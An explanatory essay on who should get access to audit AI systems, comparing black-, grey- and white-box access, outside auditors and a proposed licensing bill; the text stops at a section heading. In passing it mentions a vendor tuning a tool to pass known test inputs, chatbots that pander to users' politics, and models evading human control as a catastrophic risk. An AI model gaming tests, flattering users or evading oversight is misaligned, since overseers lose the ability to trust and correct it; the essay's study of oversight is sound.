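# Who should be given access to audit AI systems, and on what terms

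## What an AI audit is and what access it needs

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated claim, rule or standard. The claim may be the developer's own, for instance that a hiring tool ignores age. Such checks are common in other industries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares AI audits with fuel economy testing in the American car industry, where manufacturers measure their own cars and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit the figures.

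Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but many AI models run on their developers' servers. Outsiders reach them through a website or a programming interface, without access to the training data, internal test results or staff. The developer largely decides what an auditor may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) looked at outside checks of the most capable general-purpose models at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators got only the access that ordinary users have. People disagree about who should get more, and on what terms.

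An applicant for an online tutoring job at iTutorGroup gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. This account comes from a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, as reported by the trade news site HR Dive. According to the EEOC (2022), iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and so turned away more than 200 qualified people. The company denied the allegations and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

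The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that that complaint described only a fixed rule about birth dates, which need not involve AI. A tool with no explicit rule about age is harder to check. Suppose a vendor trains a model on ten years of an employer's hiring decisions. The model gives each résumé a score between 0 and 1, and the employer's system rejects everything below a cut-off. The application has no field for date of birth, but graduation years and long careers indicate age, and applicants over 55 notice that they never get interviews.

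### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and certificates

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, warns that the terms auditing, red-teaming and evaluation risk losing their meaning because so many people use them interchangeably. *Audit Cards* (2025) defines an evaluation as the underlying assessment that auditors run on a model during an audit. For the hiring tool, an evaluation might consist of submitting 1,000 pairs of résumés, identical except for their dates, and recording the difference in scores. That difference becomes an audit finding once someone judges it against a standard, such as the federal ban on age discrimination, and draws a conclusion.

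The choice of standard can decide an audit's outcome. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool advanced 30 per cent of applicants under 40 and 12 per cent of those over 55, the older group's ratio would be 0.4. But the rules do not require auditors to calculate ratios for age, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 55 could go through the compulsory audit without the auditor calculating that group's ratio.

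Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as adversaries, trying to provoke bad outputs or find weaknesses. Bogen notes that finding unforeseen harms takes a broad group of testers who are free to try whatever they like, while testing a particular safeguard may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol. For example, older job-seekers experimenting with the hiring tool might discover that an outdated email provider counts heavily against a résumé. A specialist would try to get signs of age past the filter that the vendor says removes them.

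Certification, a formal statement that a person, an organisation or a system meets a standard, may follow afterwards. It matters which of these holds the certificate. According to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the International Organization for Standardization uses "audit" for assessing processes and "evaluation" for assessing products. A vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate for how it manages bias testing while its product gives lower scores to everyone who graduated before 1990. Some writers prefer "assurance" for checks that cover both process and technology. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) adopts the word partly because "audit" has punitive overtones.

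### First, second and third parties

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention that classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract checks it, as when an employer tests a hiring tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body checks the product, usually against existing standards.

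Sources differ on how to classify a consultancy that the vendor pays. Under this convention, its work can count as a third-party audit. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classifies contracted evaluators as second party. Cen and Alur call them "external" auditors and reserve "third-party" for people whom the audited organisation did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. The convention excludes journalists, though Raji and colleagues, who note that such work does not conventionally count as auditing, credit them with a critical part in exposing faulty systems.

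A broad definition of "third-party audit" is the most useful for questions of access. It covers any audit by people outside both the developer and the organisation that uses the system, regardless of who pays them or whether the developer has given permission. This definition leaves open whether payment compromises an auditor.

The developer's permission makes a large practical difference to an audit. An auditor working from public access uses the product as any customer or applicant would. The tutor who changed her date of birth ran, in effect, a public-access audit with a sample of one pair, and researchers do the same on a larger scale with "sock puppet" audits, in which software impersonates many users. Public-access auditors choose their own questions and don't need the company to approve their findings, though they may take legal risks to get them. An auditor whom the developer admits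 can examine the system more deeply, using access the public does not have, but must sign a contract and accept the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues found that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, typically grant non-public access through bespoke contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### What access consists of

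*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides external access into model access, information about the model, and time. Auditors also need the right to publish, because without it they can have all three and still be unable to warn anyone.

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. This is enough to run the paired-résumé test on the hiring tool. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption, as a court does, and asks how surprising the data would be if it were true. Here the presumption is that the tool does not favour youth. If that is true, then among pairs where only one version advances, each version should win about half the time. If there are 40 such pairs and the younger version wins 34 of them, chance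 alone would favour the younger version that strongly about four times in a million. This is good evidence against the system the employer actually uses, and the auditor got it without seeing any code. Cen and Alur accordingly make black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit.

A clean result is weaker evidence than a failure, because an auditor cannot try every possible résumé. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee their absence. An auditor who varied graduation years may not have thought to vary email providers. A vendor that knows the test résumés can also adjust the tool to pass them.

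Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible outcomes. An applicant sees only a rejection, but a grey-box auditor would see the scores behind it, perhaps 0.48 for the younger version of a résumé and 0.31 for the older, even if both fell below the cut-off. The auditor can therefore learn more from the same set of résumés, because every pair gives a measured gap, not only the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails.

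White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), and retrain the model. The auditor could calculate which words in a résumé lower the score, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess applicants' ages from the activations. Casper and colleagues describe a similar test for chatbots that pander to their users' politics. If a classifier cannot recover a user's politics from the model's internals, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of answers that show none. Likewise, a probe's failure to detect age would be reassuring, but its success would not prove that age affects the score, because a model may carry information about age without using it. Under structured access, the auditor can do all of this through a controlled interface while the model stays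 with the developer.

Researchers draw the borders between these grades differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. An auditor who reports only "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little about what that access included.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, documents, internal test results, records and staff. The training data might show that the employer hired almost nobody over 50 during the ten years the data covers. That is a strong hint, but Cen and Alur caution that the same data can produce many different models, so it cannot establish how this one behaves. Details of the training procedure can expose a bad choice early. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five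 times the weight of likes in one part of its ranking formula, which amplified emotional posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Documents and interviews can also show what people knew. If the vendor's own tests had found the age gap before launch, an email approving the release could matter a great deal in court, since much of US law considers intent.

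Sometimes only records can settle the basic facts. In May 2025 a federal court let a suit over alleged age bias in Workday's screening software go forward as a collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people joined. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company also said that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features itself. Logs might show whether the software scored a particular application three years ago, but querying the software today would not.

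Auditors also need enough time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers of such models can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A week would be plenty to run a ready-made set of paired résumés, but hardly enough to design new tests around career gaps or the names of old software, re-run the ones that broke, and follow up on whatever the auditors found in the documents.

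The right to publish determines who else can use the result. Raji and colleagues argue that company control over publication leaves even a hired consultant's work open to manipulation, and cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit for HireVue, a maker of hiring software. Permission to publish can also be partial. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes reports that state their facts from reports that give only a conclusion drawn from private facts. An auditor of the hiring tool might publish that moving the graduation year from 1985 to 2015 raised a score by 0.17, which a rejected applicant's lawyer could use. If the auditor may publish only that the tool complies, based on confidential evidence, the applicant can rely only on the auditor's reputation.

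### Who should get in

There are four main answers to the question of who should audit AI systems. Raji and colleagues want a wide range of outsiders, including academics, civil society groups, journalists and lawyers, because people close to the affected communities look for harms that companies overlook. Brundage and colleagues want accredited professionals, working in private firms and non-profits under public oversight, much as financial auditors do. Merlin Stein and colleagues, whose proposal *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises, would use private auditors for high-volume work where risk and sensitivity are both low, and leave the most dangerous and secret matters to public bodies. The fourth answer is to let the developer choose who gets access, which is how most privileged access to frontier models already works.

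The disagreement is partly factual. If paired résumés and similar tests catch most of what matters, wide access poses little risk and there is little reason to restrict it. If the serious failures show up only in weights and internal records, somebody has to decide whom to trust with those, unless structured access can make sharing them safe. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays may see the most but also have the strongest reason to understate the problems, particularly if the developer also controls publication. Licensing and certification might keep out incompetent auditors, or might instead exclude people who would have noticed the problem. Some testers, like the tutor with her second application, will never have permission, so the law has to either protect them as auditors or treat them as people who broke the rules.

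## The case for opening access to academics, civil society, journalists and lawyers

Wirecard, a German payments company, passed several audits while its business was a fraud, until investigative journalists exposed it. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, take the case as a warning for AI. A company that knows its auditors' checklist can learn to satisfy it, so someone who isn't using the checklist has to examine the company too.

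Raji and colleagues describe a comparable failure in the testing of face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested commercial systems for years without measuring how their accuracy differed by race, although it had the systems and expertise needed. It measured this in 2019, after academics had published a similar comparison for a related technology, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

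Auditors tend to find what they look for, so opening access to people from different fields can reveal problems that one group would miss. With the hiring tool, a statistician would measure the gap in scores between older and younger applicants. A group that represents older workers might ask why the online form times out on people who type slowly. A reporter would ask the recruiters whether they ever overrule the tool, and a lawyer would want to know whether the vendor had built a fairer version and shelved it.

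The company's own auditors are unlikely to ask either. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software. Its makers attend to the police departments that buy it, but the people who live under that policing may want something different. Raji and colleagues also object to giving access only to academics, who look for novel results that may be of little use to the people a system affects. They would also certify public interest groups, law firms and journalists.

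In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and already has legal powers to get information from companies, could share that access with certified outsiders. A national database of complaints would help them decide where to look. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. They also cite evidence that people in poor neighbourhoods complain less about problems in their streets, so a database alone would steer auditors away from some of the people who most need them.

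The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers get non-public data, but only from the largest online platforms and search engines. Hartmann and colleagues found no equivalent in the EU's AI Act. Under that Act, companies that sell high-risk systems, such as hiring software, mostly check their own compliance. In the few cases where an outside assessor does the checking, the assessor can examine the training data and test the model. A university or charity that suspects one of these systems is harming people has no such right.

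Hartmann and colleagues want lawmakers to give researchers and civil society access to data and models under the AI Act, at least for high-risk systems. They would also open the DSA's scheme to non-profits and investigative journalists, and guarantee black-box access even to people without accreditation. Every audit regime that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries gives auditors some access to confidential information, and NIST tests face recognition through a special interface that lets vendors keep their models private. These precedents help answer companies that may object that wider access endangers trade secrets.

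### Academics

Academics are well placed to measure how often a system fails and for whom, with a method that others can repeat. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the classic example, used only black-box access to test three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Companies usually tested such products on collections of mostly light-skinned faces. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of the people in one collection released by NIST, so a product could fail on most of them and still score well.

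Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type of each face on a standard six-point scale. The researchers then submitted the portraits to each product and counted the errors, which came out as follows (in per cent):

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
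|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the first column might have thought any of these products good enough to use. Some of the portraits from African parliaments were worse photographs, which might have explained the errors. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both light and dark faces. The pattern held. Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, and it misclassified 23.8 per cent of them.

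Publication had an effect. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which tests current image generators for similar biases, follow-up research found that the companies had updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps. But the original test has become harder to repeat. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, says in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it no longer distributes the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. It instead offers the products' original answers, which researchers can use to recheck the arithmetic but not to test a new product on the same faces.

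Black-box tests of this kind show how a system handles the auditor's examples. To learn how it has treated real people, academics need the operator's records. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such records for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which studied about 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Researchers at pymetrics had already pooled all the applications and found no impact ratio below 0.8, the level that would normally concern a US regulator. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the data.

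Then they looked at each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to put down to chance. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions. Pooling had hidden this because jobs that favoured one group offset jobs that favoured another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose overall figures could look balanced. They add that New York City's official guidance for bias audits appears to call for merging data from different employers, so an auditor could follow it and miss the problem.

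The records also let them follow the same applicants across employers, which no single employer could do with its own files. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten, a higher share than would be expected if the decisions had been independent.

Academics paid by pymetrics had earlier inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true because the paid group checked whether the company did what it had promised, while Bommasani and colleagues checked what happened to the applicants.

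The terms of their access were unusually good. The company had 30 days to review a paper and could insist only that its confidential information be removed, though it could delay publication by another 30 days to file for a patent. It could not veto a finding, but it could end the agreement at a month's notice, and the university had to delete the data when the agreement ran out. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing anything voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory. That fear seems reasonable, since pymetrics got bad publicity for taking a risk that its competitors avoided.

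### Civil society groups

Auditors can measure bias statistically only if someone has recorded the right categories. Around 60 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not given their race, and nobody had recorded whether applicants found the games humiliating or impossible to play with a tremor. Hartmann and colleagues argue that groups close to the people affected notice harms that expert auditors don't think to count, such as when a platform censors a community or depicts it in a degrading way. These groups also hear from people who would not confide in an auditor sent by the company.

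A civil society group may need little access to test a system. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which anyone could buy, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Politicians who might have skipped a table of error rates could see that their own colleagues had been misidentified. Companies can also easily use a simple public test in their marketing. Raji and colleagues report that Clearview AI, a face recognition company, later advertised perfect accuracy under the ACLU's method while courts and regulators were dealing with complaints about how it had collected its photographs.

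Civil society groups can also question whether a system should exist at all. Amsterdam spent several years developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. One member, Anke van der Vliet, summed up the council's question as whether the system would be to her advantage or disadvantage.

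The council's objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the project. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm over all of them was disproportionate. The arithmetic partly supports this. Caseworkers were flagging about 7 per cent of people for investigation. If 3 per cent commit fraud, then even if caseworkers flagged every one of them, most of the people flagged would not have committed fraud, though some might have made mistakes that needed correcting. A test of whether errors fall equally on men and women would not reveal this, because it starts from the assumption that the city should be screening everyone.

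The city went ahead anyway. The council could object, but it could not test the model itself or make the city stop, and this lack of power is the main weakness of this group. Larger organisations run into similar obstacles. Amnesty International researched fraud detection in Denmark's welfare system between 2022 and 2024, according to an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Amnesty asked NNIT, a contractor, about its agreements with the Danish authorities, but NNIT declined to give details, citing its duty of confidentiality. NNIT also did not say whether it had checked the human rights risks before taking the work.

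### Journalists

The Amsterdam council never saw how its objections compared with the model's results, but reporters did. Reporters are experienced in finding out how institutions behave and what they have kept from the public, and they can interview insiders and search official archives as well as examine the software. In early 2023 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent Amsterdam a public records request for Smart Check's code and documentation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the reporters' surprise when the city complied at once.

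Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code of Rotterdam's fraud model for *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), these materials allowed its reporters to analyse a system that used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. The city told them it had never run the code meant to check whether the model singled out vulnerable groups. France's social security agency likewise admitted that it had never audited its model for bias. An auditor given only the models would not have learned either fact.

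Amsterdam's model was a better test of whether careful design works. It used 15 characteristics, left out gender and nationality, and flagged any application with a score above 0.56. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. The reporters asked how many people in each group the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed.

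These four counts are enough to calculate several measures of fairness, which gave conflicting results for the city's first model. The model flagged 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, including 18 who had done nothing that warranted an investigation. It flagged 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. A non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to face a needless investigation. But among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong about 40 per cent of the Dutch and only 33 per cent of the non-Dutch, so an official who looked only at flagged cases might have concluded that it was harder on the Dutch.

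The city chose to equalise the share of each group that it wrongly flagged. It changed the weights of past cases in the training data, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The reporters found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. When the city tried the new model on live applications in 2023, the bias by nationality returned in the opposite direction, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased, but their chance of finding something barely changed. The city shelved the model that November.

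Amsterdam had discovered much of this itself, and it deserves credit for stopping the project. The reporters added a check by people with no stake in it, and published the totals so that readers could try other measures of fairness. They still had to trust the city's figures, and although they saw no sign of tampering, the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

The dispute over which measure to use goes back at least to 2016, when ProPublica, another non-profit newsroom, investigated COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and used court records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those with no new charges, the software had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per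 cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

Both sides could be right. If two groups reoffend at different rates, and a higher-risk label is equally but imperfectly reliable for both, the software must differ between the groups in the share of people who don't reoffend that it wrongly labels higher-risk, the share of reoffenders it misses, or both. Previously, a company had chosen which of these a court should care about. ProPublica's investigation put that choice before the public without settling it. The reporters also had court records showing who was charged again. Auditors of hiring tools have no equivalent because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, nobody can know how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

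In all three investigations, the reporters got their material from public authorities. Public records laws generally don't cover private companies, so a newspaper that wants to investigate a bank's credit model or a chatbot usually has to rely on black-box tests, leaks and former employees. Reporters also have to know that a system exists. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check and describes its purpose, but Raji and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms. Few newsrooms will retest a model every year after publishing a story about it.

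### Lawyers

A gap in scores does not by itself show that anyone broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they could not say whether it had a less discriminatory alternative that would have served employers equally well. Such an alternative can matter in a US discrimination case, and lawyers can seek evidence of one. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge can enforce these demands.

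Sometimes the threat of a trial is enough to secure access. In 2019 the ACLU settled a case against Facebook on behalf of fair housing groups, a trade union and individual job-seekers, among others. Raji and colleagues cite the case to show how much effort access can take, because the plaintiffs had to negotiate the right to study discrimination in Facebook's advertising system as a condition of the settlement. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating against minority users in housing and job advertisements, but it took repeated audits to reveal that the discrimination was continuing.

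Lawyers can sometimes get more data through a lawsuit than most researchers could hope to get by asking. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles in ChatGPT. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge, ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy and that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

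This access was tightly restricted. A protective order limits who may see the conversations and what they may do with them, so the Times's lawyers cannot simply pass them to its reporters. In a related case in 2024, OpenAI agreed to let authors' representatives inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. The representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring recording devices. Such rules make judges more willing to order disclosure. But the lawyers are looking for evidence of copying rather than for problems such as bad medical advice, and if they do come across a danger unrelated to the case, the rules may prevent them from warning anyone.

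A lawsuit can also end before the facts come out. In 2020 the British Home Office agreed to abandon an algorithm for sorting visa applications after the legal non-profit Foxglove helped to sue the department. That was a good result for future applicants, but the government avoided a hearing at which a court would have examined how the algorithm worked.

Lawyers can also keep audits secret. In the United States, legal privilege generally protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and a related rule protects much of what lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. An employer worried about its hiring tool can therefore have its law firm commission the audit. If the auditor finds that the tool rejects older applicants, the employer may be able to withhold the report even from a court. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the applicants' lawyers can still demand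 the scores and have their own expert repeat the analysis, but only after they suspect a problem and bring a case.

An audit under legal privilege helps the public only if the company chooses to act on it. There is a reasonable argument for this secrecy, because a company that had to publish every bad result might decide not to look for problems. But the case for giving lawyers access rests on their acting for the people affected, so it does not extend to lawyers hired by the company being audited.

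### Skill and agendas

Critics of wide access say that many of these outsiders don't know enough to audit an AI system, and Hartmann and colleagues concede that some lack the technical knowledge or the staff. The Amsterdam council could not have calculated the model's error rates from the code. But the council's main objection did not depend on the code, and Deloitte did not raise the same objection despite its expertise. When a question needs statistics, groups can work together, as Lighthouse Reports did with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. It makes sense to match the access to the question, so that a welfare group gets documents and test results while a team that can use a model file gets the file.

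Lack of money is harder to overcome. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has warned that relying on outside audits shifts the work from the companies to researchers and communities who cannot afford it. Hartmann and colleagues discuss this warning and propose public funding, with outside audits as one safeguard among several. Without that funding, a right of access would mostly benefit wealthy universities and large newspapers.

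The other complaint is that outsiders have an agenda. Amsterdam's project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council for it ever to accept Smart Check. Campaigners do want particular outcomes, and someone who calculates ten measures of fairness can publish only the worst one. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers could quickly check such a claim, and that civil society groups would not want to ruin their reputations. The reputation argument is weak, because a consultancy could make it too.

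Having a second team check the findings is a better answer, but it only works if that team can get the evidence. ProPublica published its COMPAS data, so other researchers could reanalyse the scores, and this made the argument about fairness much clearer. Nobody can do the same with the pymetrics data unless the company agrees to share it again. A law that opens access to outsiders should therefore give a rival team the same data on the same terms, even if it thinks the first team was unfair to the company.

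Nearly all of this evidence concerns systems that judge or sort people, in hiring, welfare, policing and the courts. The people affected there know things that the developer does not. It is much weaker evidence for giving the same groups deep access to a frontier model in order to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A welfare group has no special insight into that question, and careless handling of the answer could itself be dangerous. For harms of the first kind, the four groups compare as follows:

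| Group | Question it is well placed to answer | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | How often does the system fail, and for whom? | Black-box access for controlled tests; individual records and scores to study real decisions | Preference for publishable questions; reliance on companies that can withdraw |
| Civil society groups | What harm do the people affected experience, and should the system exist? | Black-box access, documents on its purpose and inputs, results for each group | Little money or technical staff; no power to make anyone respond |
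| Journalists | How do people use the system, and what has its operator kept quiet? | Public records, code, outcome data and sources inside the organisation | Weak rights against private companies; little follow-up after publication |
| Lawyers for those affected | Did anyone break the law, and what did they know? | Training data, logs, internal documents and sworn testimony | Focus on the legal claim; confidentiality orders and settlements that hide the evidence |

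## The case for licensed professional auditors

An auditor checking whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons work has to learn how they work, and that knowledge would also be useful to someone trying to get around them. This is the main argument for giving deep access to a few expert bodies rather than to everyone with a good question. Financial audits already work this way. A qualified auditor reads a firm's invoices and contracts in confidence and publishes an opinion for shareholders, who don't see the documents themselves. An auditor who does this badly can lose the right to practise.

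Brundage and colleagues propose a similar profession for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would be private firms and non-profits, so that the public would not have to rely on companies checking themselves or on governments having enough experts. Some of the co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models and could expect more work if the proposal were adopted.

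In their view, publishing more information would not remove the need for such auditors. Suppose a company announces that its model refused 98 per cent of dangerous questions about biology. A reader cannot tell which questions the company used, whether it tested the version that customers get, or whether it left out a worse result. If the company published everything, anyone could study the dangerous questions that the model answered, and most readers would still need an expert to interpret the rest. An auditor could examine the test in confidence and tell the public whether the 98 per cent figure is misleading.

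Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process, and the company's allocation of computing power and governance records. How much they saw would depend on the claim they were auditing. The most sensitive material might be shown to only some of the auditors, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that were too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors only a summary, though they would then have to trust that system.

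The audit would cover the whole company, because a model that does well in tests can still cause harm if a thief copies its weights or managers ignore a warning. Staff may also be using a more capable, unreleased model. The proposal lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose their own measures. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

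Financial auditors usually report on a year that has already ended, but an AI developer can change its model the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Some checks of fast-changing software would run continuously, while a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

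### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be anything from a week of testing to a long investigation, so readers cannot tell from the word "audited" how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Because the levels do not grade the model itself, an audit at a high level could still find that the model is dangerous.

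At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one particular system. If a developer claims that its newest model will not help a novice grow a dangerous virus, they might report that the version they received refused their questions, assuming that customers get the same version. AAL-1 is the best that current practice achieves, and the proposal makes it the starting point for frontier AI in general.

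At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company more broadly. They might use deployment records to confirm which version of the model customers get, and ask staff whether anyone inside the company uses the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. They might compare the company's records of its training runs with its use of computing power to see whether it had trained an undisclosed model. AAL-4 is meant to rule out any significant deception by the company, so the auditors' conclusions would have to be reliable even if managers had falsified the logs and coached the staff.

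Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to change this. For now, even the best auditor with the best access could not rule out that a determined developer had hidden something important. Financial auditors can also be deceived, as the Wirecard fraud showed, but they can compare a company's books with outside evidence such as bank statements. An AI auditor has few records that the developer did not create.

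### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how a government might create such a profession. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It comes from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

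The bill covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its requirements increase with the developer's size. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the past three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess them.

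A company has to pass both tests to count as very large, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not qualify. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers found cheaper ways to build equally dangerous models.

IVOs would deal only with catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping to create a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. An IVO would not check whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants, so the bill does little for most of the people discussed in the case for wider access.

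The IVO would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which under the bill means the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An accountant auditing a company doesn't have to decide whether it does more good than harm. Suppose one IVO puts the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people at one in 1,000, and another puts it at one in 100,000. The first expects an average of 10 deaths a year and the second 0.1. If both think the model will help doctors save five extra lives a year, the first should fail the model and the second should pass it. They could disagree like this after seeing the same evidence, because nobody has much data on how often such attacks happen.

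#### Getting a licence

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get problems fixed, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The rules would also have to make IVOs disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

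It is unclear how independent an IVO can be when the developer hires it. The bill leaves most of this problem to the Under Secretary's rules.

#### Access and its limits

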